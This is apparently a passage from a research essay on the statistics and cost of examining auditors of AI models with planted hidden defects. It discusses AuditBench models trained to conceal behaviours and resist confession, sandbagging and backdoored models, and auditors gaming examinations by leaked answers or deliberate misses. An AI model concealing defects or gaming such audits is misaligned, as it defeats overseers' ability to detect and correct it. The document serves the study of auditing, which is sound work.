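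Evidence from ordinary AI tests suggests that 0.3 is a reasonable value of ρ for an example. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports figures for a mathematics test that presents each problem in ten languages. Allowing for the clusters made the standard error (the typical error of an average due to chance) 1.88 times as large. The design effect is the square of this ratio, or about 3.5, which implies a ρ of 0.28 for ten versions of one problem. The ρ for four versions of one planted behaviour may be higher or lower.

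The calculation so far treats behaviours as the only source of correlation, but a rival may want a bound that also holds for other training methods. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits for the two configurations that used documents. Since the overall figure was 58.0%, its success rate on models trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. The difference between the two training methods works out to 29% of the variance in the results. With a ρ of 0.29 and clusters of 28 models, the design effect is 8.8, so the 56 models give about as much information as six independent ones. Two training methods are too few to estimate ρ reliably or to give much confidence about a third.

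At worst, the training configuration alone determines the result, so the 56 detections amount to four independent successes and the bound rises to 53%. For a claim about other base models, the 56 models count as a single example. The effective sample size therefore depends on how far the rival wants to generalise, and the examiner should state this along with the bound.

### Sixteen audits of the same model

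Repeating audits is the easiest way to make a sample look large. If the agent had succeeded in all 896 audits with one tool, the formula for independent trials would put its miss rate below 0.33%. Relying on that figure would be a serious mistake, because the 896 audits cover only 56 models and 14 behaviours.

Repeated trials on the same model average out the auditor's luck on that model, but not the luck of which models the examiner happened to make. The same is true of the hundreds of draws on two clean models in Prasanna and colleagues' game.

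Miller separates these two kinds of luck in an example where the chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Asking every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. The reduction can never exceed two-thirds. If test models take the place of questions, an unlimited number of audits of one model gives only as much precision as auditing three models once each. Sixteen audits of each of 56 models give as much precision as single audits of 149 different models, not 896, even if the models are independent.

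The design effect gives a similar limit. As the number of trials per cluster grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ. With 14 behaviours and a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size can't exceed 47, no matter how many related models the examiner trains or how often the auditor examines them.

An auditor could instead run 16 times in a real audit and combine the results into one verdict. The 16 runs then form one trial, and the combined verdict may well detect more than a single run. If each run independently had the 17-in-64 chance of recognising a model that agrees with users too readily, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the 16 succeeded. But 16 runs would also produce 160 guesses, and the benchmark has no clean models with which to measure how many false alarms those guesses would cause.

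Despite these limits, the benchmark suits its main purpose of comparing tools. It tests every tool on the same 56 models, so an unusually hard model lowers every tool's score. Miller recommends analysing the differences between paired results because some of the variation between questions cancels out. A bound on a single auditor's miss rate doesn't benefit from this cancellation.

### How an average hides a blind spot

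Suppose an auditor finds every defect in 13 of the 14 classes and misses every defect in the fourteenth. If the examiner picks classes at random with equal probability, the auditor's true miss rate is 1 in 14, or 7.1%. It has a 20% chance of passing the earlier examination of 76 models with three misses allowed. If it passed, it would be correctly certified as having a miss rate below 10%, but the certificate would be worthless against a state that had discovered the weakness and used only defects of the fourteenth class.

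If the examiner instead uses four models from each class, this auditor will find 52 of 56 defects, a detection rate of 93%. Even if all 56 trials are treated as independent, the upper bound on the average miss rate is 15.6%. The examiner would have to count each class separately to see that all four misses are in the same class.

Large changes of this type were not visible in the real agent's average. When the researchers gave it summaries from Petri, a tool that automatically holds test conversations with a model, its overall success rate fell only from 35.5% to 30.9%. But its successes on excessive agreement rose from 17 to 41 out of 64, while those on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. A rival that cared about one of these behaviours would learn little from the two averages.

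One remedy is to bound each class separately, but this takes many more models. After four flawless trials, the upper bound on a class's miss rate is still 53%. Bounding all 14 classes at 10% takes 29 flawless trials in each, or 14 × 29 = 406 models. If the rival wants to publish all 14 bounds with 95% confidence that every one is correct, each class needs 54 models, for a total of 756. If the rival instead rejects any auditor with a miss in any class, 406 models are enough, because that rule needs no correction for multiple tests.

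But few good auditors would pass the 406-model examination. One that misses 2% of defects in every class would get the required perfect score only 0.03% of the time. Allowing up to three misses per class, with 76 models in each, raises its chance of passing to 38% but requires 1,064 models.

Even these totals assume independence within each class. Twenty-nine models loyal to the same country and trained from one set of generated conversations could again count as only a few, because they would need to differ in the ways that real defects of that class might. Someone also has to choose the classes. A class that is too broad can include a kind of defect that the auditor consistently misses, and testing a list of classes can't bound the miss rate for a kind of defect that nobody thought to include.

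### Letting the results set the correlation

When an auditor does miss some defects, the examiner can use the pattern of misses to estimate the correlation. Cluster-robust standard errors do this without assuming any particular distribution of difficulty. Let s be 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss, and let s̄ be the average over all n trials. The formula that Miller gives is

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

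SE is the standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different trials in the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. In one reading test with several questions per passage, it grew to 3.05 times the ordinary figure, so the questions provided only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would have.

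The method assumes that the clusters are independent, and it needs a fairly large number of them, so fourteen behaviours are probably too few. Its interval, like the ordinary normal interval, also has zero width when the auditor finds every defect.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approach on thousands of small simulated data sets with known success rates, checking how often each type of interval contained the true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) For clustered questions, both the ordinary and the cluster-robust normal intervals contained the true rate too rarely when samples were small. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters was accurate at every sample size.

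That model is a beta-binomial, which draws a miss rate for each class from a beta distribution around the overall rate and treats the trials within a class as independent given that rate. A parameter d controls how much the classes differ, and the correlation between two trials in the same class is 1/(d + 1). A large d means all classes are about equally hard, while a d near zero means the auditor finds nearly everything in some classes and almost nothing in the others.

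If d is known, the model gives an exact bound, which is 7.8% for 56 detections in 14 classes with a ρ of 0.3. The simpler design-effect method gave 9.7%, so it was cautious in this case. If d is unknown, the examiner needs a prior for it. With the priors that Bowyer and colleagues used in their simulations, the 95% bound is about 13%. Their prior for d gives a 50% chance that the correlation is above 0.59, and a flawless result does little to change this. A developer could bring the bound down towards 5% without training another model by choosing a prior that favours low correlations.

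### Borrowing strength between classes

The beta-binomial is a simple hierarchical model, meaning it describes variation at more than one level. Such models can also estimate a miss rate for each class from only a few trials per class. They use partial pooling, which combines a class's own results with the average for all classes.

Suppose the overall miss rate is 10% and ρ is 0.3, so d is 2.33. The overall average then counts as much as 2.33 trials in each class. For a class in which the auditor missed all four defects, the estimated miss rate is (0.233 + 4) ÷ (2.33 + 4), or 67%, instead of the observed 100%. For a class with no misses in four trials, the estimate is 3.7% instead of zero. The average has less influence on classes with more trials.

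*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners with biology tasks, shows how to check whether pooling is justified. The researchers fitted models that treated five tasks separately and models that partially pooled them. They then tested how well the participant-level versions predicted results left out of the fit, and chose the partially pooled one.

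More elaborate models can deal with several kinds of cluster at once. For the benchmark, one could write

log odds of detection = overall level + behaviour effect + training effect + model effect

and let the data determine how much each effect varies. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend explicit models of this general type in a report for the US standards agency NIST. They use them to show how much of the variation comes from each source and how difficult each test item is. The UK's AI Security Institute has released a Bayesian framework called HiBayES for the same purpose, and warns that ignoring the levels in test data can make an AI system look either better or worse than it is.

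These methods make good use of scarce data, but a rival should be wary of their assumption that the classes are random draws from a common population. Partial pooling relies on this assumption to use results on flattery and invented citations to help estimate the miss rate for secret loyalty. But a state hiding a defect will choose the class that the auditor is worst at, and pooling pulls the estimated miss rate for that class towards those of the others. In the example above, the average miss rate is 10%, yet under the statistical model about one new class in 22 would have a miss rate above 50%. The rival should ask for both the average miss rate and the proportion of classes expected to exceed 50%.

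### Advice for evaluations with fewer than 100 items

Recent papers on small AI evaluations agree that the usual error bars are too narrow. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Like Brown and colleagues, they consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too cautious, though a distrustful rival still has reason to want the guarantee that Clopper-Pearson provides. For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian model.

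Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compares methods for samples below 100 and warns against the bootstrap. This popular technique draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. If the auditor found every defect, every new sample is perfect too, so the bootstrap reports no uncertainty. The paper's accompanying software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. The benchmark's 14 behaviours would be one short of that minimum if they were the only independent units.

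Some papers propose adding trials until the result is precise enough. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends sampling until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to decide when to stop repeating an item and when to stop the whole evaluation. An examiner who adopts such a rule should check whether the interval describes only the tested models or also covers others. Repeated audits of the same 56 models can give a very precise success rate for those models while leaving the uncertainty about other models almost unchanged.

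Arawjo also identifies an error that more trials don't reduce. Many evaluations, including this benchmark, use an AI judge to score the answers, and researchers often treat its scores as correct if it usually agrees with people. In his simulations, this practice produced false findings even when agreement was high. He recommends having people score a sample of the same answers, estimating the judge's bias from the differences and correcting the result. For example, if a judge wrongly accepted a tenth of the lists with no correct guess, a reported success rate of 58% would correspond to a true rate of 53%. Training another hundred models would not reduce that error, because the same judge scores every audit.

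## How much evidence does a distrustful rival need?

The rival needs a prior to calculate the probability that the auditor's miss rate is below 10%, because a confidence level doesn't give that probability. The prior is the rival's belief about the miss rate before the examination. The rival updates it with the results to get a posterior, which is its belief afterwards.

### From prior to posterior

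The usual prior for a miss rate is a beta distribution. With parameters a and b, it gives each possible miss rate p a weight proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

If the auditor's miss rate is p, the chance of k misses in n independent trials is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, which gives

p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1)

The posterior is also a beta distribution, so Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, treat the prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. The update adds the new misses to *a* and the new detections to *b*.

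Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every miss rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n flawless trials, the probability that the miss rate is above 10% is 0.9^(n + 1). This probability first drops below 5% after 28 trials, when it is 4.7%.

The confidence bound needed 29 trials, close to the Bayesian number, but the two results mean different things. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calls the difference radical. The confidence bound is based on how rarely a poor auditor would get a perfect score. The Bayesian result is that, given the perfect score, the miss rate has a 95% probability of being below 10%. The rival wants to know this probability, but the 95% figure holds only for someone who started with that prior.

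A more sceptical rival might start with a Beta(5, 5) prior, which is centred on a miss rate of 50% and puts 90% of its weight between 25% and 75%. The calculation is then the same as if the auditor had already missed four of nine trials before the examination. Bounding the miss rate at 10% takes 89 trials when four are misses, so this rival needs 80 more trials, all without a miss.

The next table gives the calculated results for five priors.

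| Prior | Probability of a miss rate below 10% before the examination | Flawless trials needed to reach 95% | Probability after 29 of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 20% | 18 | 99% |
| Beta(1, 9), like one miss in ten earlier trials | 61% | 20 | 98% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 10% | 28 | 96% |
| Beta(2, 2), mildly sceptical | 3% | 43 | 84% |
| Beta(5, 5), sceptical | 0.1% | 80 | 33% |

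After watching the same auditor find 29 out of 29 defects, one state can therefore be 96% sure that the auditor's miss rate is below 10% while another is 33% sure, without either having made a mistake. The sceptic could point to the missed defect in the sandbagging game, and the other state could reply that a different team's result proves little about this auditor. More evidence would bring their estimates closer, since even the sceptic would be 98.7% sure after 100 flawless trials.

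### Informative priors and the objection to them

An informative prior includes what someone already knows. Winkler and colleagues argue that such priors matter most when the event has never occurred, because the data then do little to correct a bad starting point. Their example is a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients on a new agent had one. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. A doctor who expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was less than five times as high, would get an upper bound of 0.11%.

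A rival can also be too cautious about false alarms. If it uses an upper bound on the false-alarm rate in its calculations, it will take a real alarm less seriously than it should. The same problem arises in medical screening. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using an estimate based on everything the doctors knew about the test.

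A rival could object that whoever chooses the prior decides the answer, even when the prior is meant to express ignorance. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues found that common "noninformative" priors gave 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. Kerman warns that a Beta(a, a) prior with a tiny a can make a single trial look conclusive. By calculation, a rival with a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior would be 98% sure of a miss rate below 10% after one detection, because under that prior, nearly every auditor is either perfect or useless.

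The objection is stronger for AI auditors than in medicine, because the doctor had years of data on the old agent and no AI auditor has a comparable record. Winkler and colleagues also dismiss the uniform prior as unrealistic because it puts half its probability on rates above 50%. That assumption is absurd for a drug reaction, but less so for the miss rate of an auditor looking for well-hidden defects.

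### When a perfect score looks suspicious

So far the rival has doubted the auditor but trusted the examination. Suppose it also thinks there is a 5% chance that someone gave the auditor the answers, in which case a perfect score was certain. For an honest auditor, the uniform prior makes every number of misses from 0 to 29 equally likely, so the chance of a perfect score is 1 in 30. After 29 detections out of 29, the probability of a leak is

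0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/30) = 61%

If the rival had started at 1%, it would now be at 23%.

Each additional flawless trial raises the odds of a leak, because a perfect score on n models has a probability of 1/(n + 1) for an honest auditor but is certain for one that has the answers. If there was a leak, the results are not evidence of the auditor's skill, and the rival returns to its original 10% probability that the miss rate is below 10%. The figures below combine the two possibilities.

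| Perfect score on | Leak (5% at the start) | Miss rate below 10% (5% at the start) | Leak (1% at the start) | Miss rate below 10% (1% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models | 24% | 38% | 6% | 45% |
| 15 models | 46% | 49% | 14% | 72% |
| 29 models | 61% | 43% | 23% | 76% |
| 59 models | 76% | 32% | 38% | 66% |
| 99 models | 84% | 24% | 50% | 55% |

A rival that starts with a 5% suspicion never becomes more than 49% sure that the auditor is good, however many test models the trial includes. It can reach 95% only if its initial suspicion is below about 0.11%.

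The result also depends on how well the rival expects an honest auditor to score. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, a 5% suspicion of cheating rises only to 18% after a score of 29 out of 29, because a good auditor could easily have achieved it honestly. With Beta(5, 5), the same suspicion rises to 99.5%, so a rival that doubts both the auditor and the examination will be almost certain that a perfect score came from cheating.

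In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Confidence in the suspect's guilt then starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. They also cite an ancient Jewish rule that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant if all of them found him guilty.

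Suspicion of this kind exposed a leak in 2003 at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of four mock attacks, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. According to the US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the participating guards had viewed the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Several current and former guards said that such leaks went back to the mid-1980s, although the inspectors found no documents to confirm this.

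A test leaked again at Y-12 in 2012, during an inspection that followed a security breach. *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* describes how the government emailed the test to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guard company. Shift captains and their subordinates then used it as a "training aid", although its heading identified it as the test key. A rival that knew this history could reasonably start at 5%.

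### What reduces the suspicion

The rival can make the test models itself and tell nobody which are defective. If this cuts its initial suspicion to 0.1%, a rival using a uniform prior reaches 95% confidence after 38 flawless trials, ten more than it would need with no suspicion. But the other state may then fear that the rival will mislabel models to make the auditor fail. To address this, each state could supply its own set and rely mainly on the results from that set, which roughly doubles the number of models. Comparing results between the two sets would also be useful, because an auditor that does much better on one state's models may have had help from that state.

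Sealed answers are a weaker safeguard. If the examiner gives both states the answers in a sealed file before the first trial, nobody can change them afterwards, but whoever made the models can still leak them. At Y-12 in 2003, the guard company helped plan the tests its own guards took, and the Inspector General called for stronger "firewalls" between the two roles. An examiner of AI auditors could keep the people who train the models away from the auditors.

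An occasional miss can also reassure the rival. If a leak guarantees a perfect score, a single miss rules the leak out. A rival that starts with a 5% suspicion of a leak and a uniform prior on the miss rate would be 95% sure that the miss rate is below 10% if the auditor found 44 of 45 defects, but only 36% sure if it found all 45.

That advantage disappears once auditors know about it, because a cheat can miss one on purpose. If an auditor with the answers deliberately missed one half of the time, one miss in 29 would still leave a 44% probability of a leak. Cheats don't always get high scores either. PBS reported that American nuclear missile officers shared answers to proficiency exams between November 2011 and November 2013. Yet Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test scores fell flat during alleged cheating* cites records showing that scores in the summer of 2013 were among the lowest of the year.

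According to Exchange Monitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal*, the officers cheated because they felt under pressure to get perfect scores, though none of them needed the answers to reach the 90% pass mark. The Air Force has since recorded only passes and fails. A rival needs the number of misses for its calculations, so an examiner should still record it but give no extra credit for a perfect score.

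### Agreeing before the examination

Lindley and Singpurwalla's *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries* (1991) studies a manufacturer that offers to run an agreed experiment in the hope of changing a doubtful consumer's mind. Their *Adversarial Life Testing* (1993) lets the two sides hold different priors but requires the manufacturer to know the consumer's criteria in advance, so the manufacturer can calculate whether the experiment is worth running. An auditor with a true miss rate of 2% has a 57% chance of completing the 28 flawless trials needed to convince a rival with a uniform prior, but only a 20% chance of completing the 80 needed to convince the rival with the Beta(5, 5) prior.

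The simplest agreement is to use a fixed confidence bound, such as 29 out of 29. The states don't have to reveal their priors or agree on one, and neither can change the result by changing its beliefs. But a sceptical state may accept the rule and still distrust the auditor, as the 33% figure shows.

They could instead adopt a shared sceptical prior. If both accept Beta(5, 5), 80 flawless trials will satisfy them. But that prior would be hard to justify over a harsher one, and a state that wants to prevent inspections could insist on Beta(10, 10), which would raise the number to 135.

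A third option is a bound that holds over a range of priors. Zhao and colleagues developed one for self-driving cars, called conservative Bayesian inference. It asks for a single belief instead of a whole distribution, namely the probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this belief. If nothing has failed, that prior puts probability θ exactly at the target and the rest just above the rate that the tester wants to rule out. For an auditor, with 10% as the rate to rule out, the number of flawless trials needed for 95% is

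n = ln[0.95(1 − θ) ÷ 0.05θ] ÷ ln[(1 − ε) ÷ 0.9]

Suppose the target is a miss rate of 2%. If both states think there is at least a 50% chance that the auditor meets it, 35 flawless trials are enough, whatever the rest of their priors. If the less trusting state puts the chance at 10%, they need 61, and at 1% they need 89. Conservative Bayesian inference can therefore require more or less evidence than a confidence bound. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The Bayesian method requires 69 million miles for someone 90% sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for someone 10% sure.

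Protecting against the worst prior can require many more test runs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start with software reliability claims that would take 4,602 flawless runs to support under a uniform prior. When they keep only a few facts about that prior and assume the worst about the rest, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 52,000 runs. They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, so the states have to fix the claim first.

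If the range includes the belief that a good auditor never misses a defect, one miss rules out every good auditor under that belief, and no number of later detections can restore confidence. The states can avoid this by agreeing that no auditor is perfect. If they accept that even the best auditors miss at least 0.5% of defects, and each initially gives a 50% chance that the auditor meets the 2% target, 60 detections out of 61 will satisfy both.

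The states could use this calculation to decide how many models the examination needs, then write only that number and the number of permitted misses into the agreement. The pass mark would be as simple as a fixed confidence bound, but each state would know beforehand that a pass would convince it, provided it trusted that the answers had stayed secret.

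## What do test models cost, and can fewer suffice?

An examination with 29 planted-defect models and 29 clean ones is small by statistical standards, but it still requires making and checking 58 models and paying auditors to study them. Human auditors' time would probably be the largest expense. If the auditor is an AI system, making the models may cost more than auditing them.

### What goes into one trial

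The examiner first needs training data, which *AuditBench* generated in two ways. To train a behaviour by example, *AuditBench* used 3,000 conversations in which an AI model acted out the behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the trained model normal in most situations. To train a behaviour by description, it used 40,000 AI-written documents about fictional tests that revealed the behaviour. Using both methods for all 14 behaviours takes 84,000 conversations and 560,000 documents.

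Training takes fairly little compute because the researchers used low-rank adapters. An adapter trains two thin matrices and adds their product to one of the model's weight matrices, whose own values stay fixed during training. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 64 trains about one million numbers instead of 67 million. One pass through the data was enough to plant a behaviour in a model with 70 billion parameters.

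The models then confessed too easily, so the researchers trained a second adapter to discourage confession. For the training data, an automated interrogator tried to extract admissions from an AI model role-playing one with the hidden behaviour, and another AI system rewrote the answers that revealed it. The data also included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, so that the model would keep it while learning to hide it.

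The next step is to show that the defect is present. For each model, *AuditBench* generated 50 scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, had an AI judge score the responses, and compared the scores with those of the original Llama model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt Anthropic's hidden-objective model on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on ten of the reward-model errors, including five that the model had never practised, with 100 prompts for each.

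Taylor and colleagues set a stricter rule for their sandbagging models. Unlocking a model had to raise its score by at least ten percentage points, and the gain also had to be statistically significant on 100 samples under McNemar's test. This test counts only the questions that one version, locked or unlocked, gets right and the other gets wrong. If unlocking fixes ten answers and spoils none, the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.002, under the limit of 0.05. If it fixes 20 and spoils ten, the gain is still ten points but the p-value is 0.099, and the examiner would have to reject the model or collect more samples.

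Some models will fail these checks. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model on pairs of better and worse answers. When they tried training only on examples of the bad behaviour, the model extended it less well to errors it hadn't been trained on. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists 19,264 models in the programme's data sets and another 28,235 left over. Those left over either missed the accuracy requirements or were extras, so the failure rate is unknown, but an examiner should plan to train more models than it needs.

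A matching clean model needs similar training and its own checks. This can be harder than planting a defect, because training can damage a model by accident. Two of Taylor and colleagues' three benign models lost about ten points on a hacking test, twice the permitted loss, so the red team had to leave that test out for both. The third was just a copy of a small public model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

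Last, the auditors have to be paid. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had 160 person-hours for five models in the first phase and 80 more in the second, when it could also train the models. That is 32 person-hours per model without training and 48 in total. Both figures leave out the time the team spent preparing its methods beforehand, and they may be too low for a good audit, since the team ran out of time.

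### A budget in hours and dollars

The following totals multiply those hours by the number of models.

| Examination | Models | Hours at 32 per model | Hours at 48 per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 defective, 29 clean | 58 | 1,856 | 2,784 |
| 76 defective, 76 clean | 152 | 4,864 | 7,296 |
| 299 defective, none clean | 299 | 9,568 | 14,352 |

If a person works 1,800 hours a year, the smallest examination takes about one person-year and the largest more than five. The examination in the last row bounds the miss rate at 1% but does not measure false alarms.

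The hours needed depend heavily on the method. In Anthropic's saboteur audit, an automated agent did most of the auditing, and one person studied the results for five models in two hours. At that pace, 58 models would take about 23 hours, but the defects in those five were overt.

Estimating the cost in money requires assumptions about prices, and the ones here are round numbers chosen for illustration. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the 40,000 documents average 1,000 tokens each, one pass takes 6 × 70 billion × 40 million operations, or about 1.7 × 10^19. A processor that sustains 300 trillion operations per second would need 16 hours. Roughly tripling that to cover the second adapter, the checks and some failed attempts gives 50 hours.

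| Item | Assumption | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the data | 80 million tokens, including discarded drafts, at $5 per million | $400 |
| Training and checks | 50 processor-hours at $3 | $150 |
| Examiner's staff | 16 hours at $100 | $1,600 |
| Auditors | 32 hours at $100 | $3,200 |
| Total | | $5,350 |

If clean models cost the same, 58 models would cost about $310,000 and 299 models would cost $1.6 million. Wages make up 90% of this, so doubling the price of computing and text would add only 10%. The estimate leaves out secure buildings, travel and negotiation. In an examination between rival states, these could easily cost more than the models.

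For an AI auditor, the last item is very small. The *AuditBench* agent writes 25,000 tokens per audit, which costs 12.5 cents at the assumed price. Reading the results of its tools and running the 70-billion-parameter model cost extra. The researchers still found full runs too expensive for testing every change to a tool, so they used cheaper substitutes during development.

Examiners can save on data by training several models on the same material. For each behaviour, *AuditBench* has two models trained on one set of documents and two trained on one set of conversations. But models that share training data are closely related, so they count as fewer independent trials. An examiner who wants 29 independent defects needs 29 sets of data.

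### Why test models wear out

According to the AFGROW DTD Handbook's *Sample Size Requirements*, examiners often reuse one set of specimens in many crack-inspection demonstrations because specimens are expensive to make, although inspecting the same crack twice doesn't count as a new trial. An inspector may not remember which of several dozen similar metal plates had the crack. But an auditor who has spent a week with a chatbot that puts chocolate in omelettes will recognise it at once, so a second trial would test the auditor's memory.

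A test model can become less useful even if the auditor never learns the right answer, because the auditor may discuss the model with colleagues, or notice a by-product of the training method and look for it next time. Releasing a model openly makes it much less useful as a test. Sheshadri and colleagues published their model with its training data, and *AuditBench* released all 56 of its models, so any auditor can practise on them and developers can train AI auditors on them. These releases help research, but a rival can't rely on an examination that includes the released models.

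The examiner can spread the cost of making the models by giving the same unpublished set to several auditors before revealing any answers. In the budget above, making the 58 models costs about $125,000, and auditing them all costs each team $186,000. If five teams share the set, the total cost per team falls by about a third, from $310,000 to $211,000. With AI auditors at an assumed $10 per audit, sharing cuts the cost per team by four-fifths, from $125,000 to $26,000.

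An examiner can keep a shared set of test models secret by running the teams' software itself, as NIST did in TrojAI. Teams submitted detection software, and NIST staff ran it on their own machines with the network disconnected, then returned the results. According to the TrojAI report, sending the models to the teams would have let people solve the puzzles by hand and learn how the planted triggers behaved. NIST also limited how often a team could submit. Without a limit, a team can adjust its software after each score until it fits that particular test set.

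TrojAI's largest round had 2,664 small text classifiers, while its three rounds with large language models had 147, 24 and 23 models. The 147 included 136 hidden test models. If about half of those had a planted trigger, as in the programme as a whole, about 68 were defective, more than twice the 29 needed for a 10% bound. An examination of that size is therefore practical, at least for automated auditors, although TrojAI's language models had at most nine billion parameters and the programme looked for only one family of defects.

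Human teams can't be run in a sealed container, but they could work at the examiner's site, on machines the examiner controls, and all finish before anyone hears a result. Each additional team still adds a chance of a leak. The teams are also tested on the same 29 defects, so if those happen to be unusually easy, every team's bound will be too low, and five certificates that look like independent evidence will all be wrong for the same reason.

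### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An examination with a fixed number of trials continues even when the outcome is no longer in doubt. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in which the examiner checks after every trial whether there is enough evidence to stop.

Suppose the two states want to pass an auditor that misses 2% of defects and reject one that misses 10%, with a 5% risk of error in each case. A miss is five times as likely from the 10% auditor as from the 2% one. A detection is slightly more likely from the 2% auditor, by a factor of 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or 1.089. The test multiplies these factors as the trials proceed, which is easier with logarithms:

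score = misses × ln 5 − detections × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.90)

The auditor fails when the score reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or 2.944, and passes when it falls to −2.944. Each detection lowers the score by 0.0852, so an auditor with no misses passes after 35 trials (2.944 ÷ 0.0852 = 34.6, rounded up). Each miss raises the score by 1.609, which takes about 19 more detections to cancel.

| Total misses | Passes at trial | Fails if the latest miss comes by trial |
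|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | Cannot fail yet |
| 1 | 55 | Cannot fail yet |
| 2 | 75 | 5 |
| 3 | 95 | 25 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 |

Wald's approximate formula gives an average of about 52 trials for the 2% auditor. Adding up the possible sequences gives an average between 54 and 55, because trials come in whole numbers and the score usually overshoots its limits a little. The 10% auditor needs about 38. By the same calculation, the 2% auditor fails about 3% of the time and the 10% auditor passes 4.9% of the time. A fixed examination needs 89 models, with four misses allowed, to give about the same protection. On average, the sequential test therefore uses nearly 40% fewer trials for the 2% auditor, and the saving is larger for the 10% auditor.

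The saving is more in auditing than in making the models. The examiner can't know in advance whether the auditor will need 35 models or 115, so it has to make a large supply or be able to make more quickly. One of AFGROW's objections to the 29-of-29 test is that after a single miss, the examiner suddenly needs at least 17 more specimens that nobody has planned for. With AI models, the examiner can at least use any surplus in the next examination, because no auditor has seen those models.

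The test can take many trials when an auditor's miss rate falls between the two rates. By an approximate calculation, an auditor that misses 5% of defects passes about half the time and needs nearly 80 trials on average. Because the test has no built-in limit on trials, the states should agree on a maximum and on what happens if the auditor reaches it. They should then recalculate both risks, since a maximum changes them.

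The examiner also has to use Wald's limits. If an examiner instead starts with 29 models and, after each miss, extends the examination to the next size in the table for a 10% bound (46, then 61, then 76), the 10% auditor has a 10.3% chance of passing, more than twice the intended risk. An examiner also can't run Wald's test and then calculate an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound from the final count, because that formula assumes that the results did not determine when testing stopped.

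Wald's test assumes independent trials drawn from one mix of defects, so the order of the models matters more than in a fixed examination. If the examiner presents the easiest models first, an auditor can pass after 35 detections without facing a hard defect. The examiner should therefore shuffle the models beforehand.

The auditor can also learn from the decision to continue. If the examination would have ended after 35 detected defects and it hasn't, the auditor can infer that it missed something and start flagging more models. Including clean models makes the count harder to guess, but they need their own sequential test, which will usually finish at a different time. The examiner should keep presenting both clean and defective models until both tests are over, even though stopping early then saves fewer models.

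### Fitting a curve to defects of different strengths

All the tests so far count detecting a blatant defect the same as detecting a faint one. The US Air Force avoids this in crack inspection by fitting a curve of the probability of detection against crack size. If the same approach worked for AI models, an examiner could report how faint a defect has to be before the auditor starts to miss it.

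One curve that AFGROW recommends assumes that the log odds of detection rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size. With s as the size or strength of the defect, it is

P(detection) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ln s − m) ÷ w))

The number m is the logarithm of the defect strength at which the auditor finds half the defects, and w sets how gradually the curve rises. A computer picks the m and w that make the observed detections and misses most likely. For example, if an auditor finds half of defects at a strength of 20% and w is 0.3, it finds 90% at a strength of 39% and 28% at a strength of 15%. A rival would learn from this that a state could hide a defect by weakening it.

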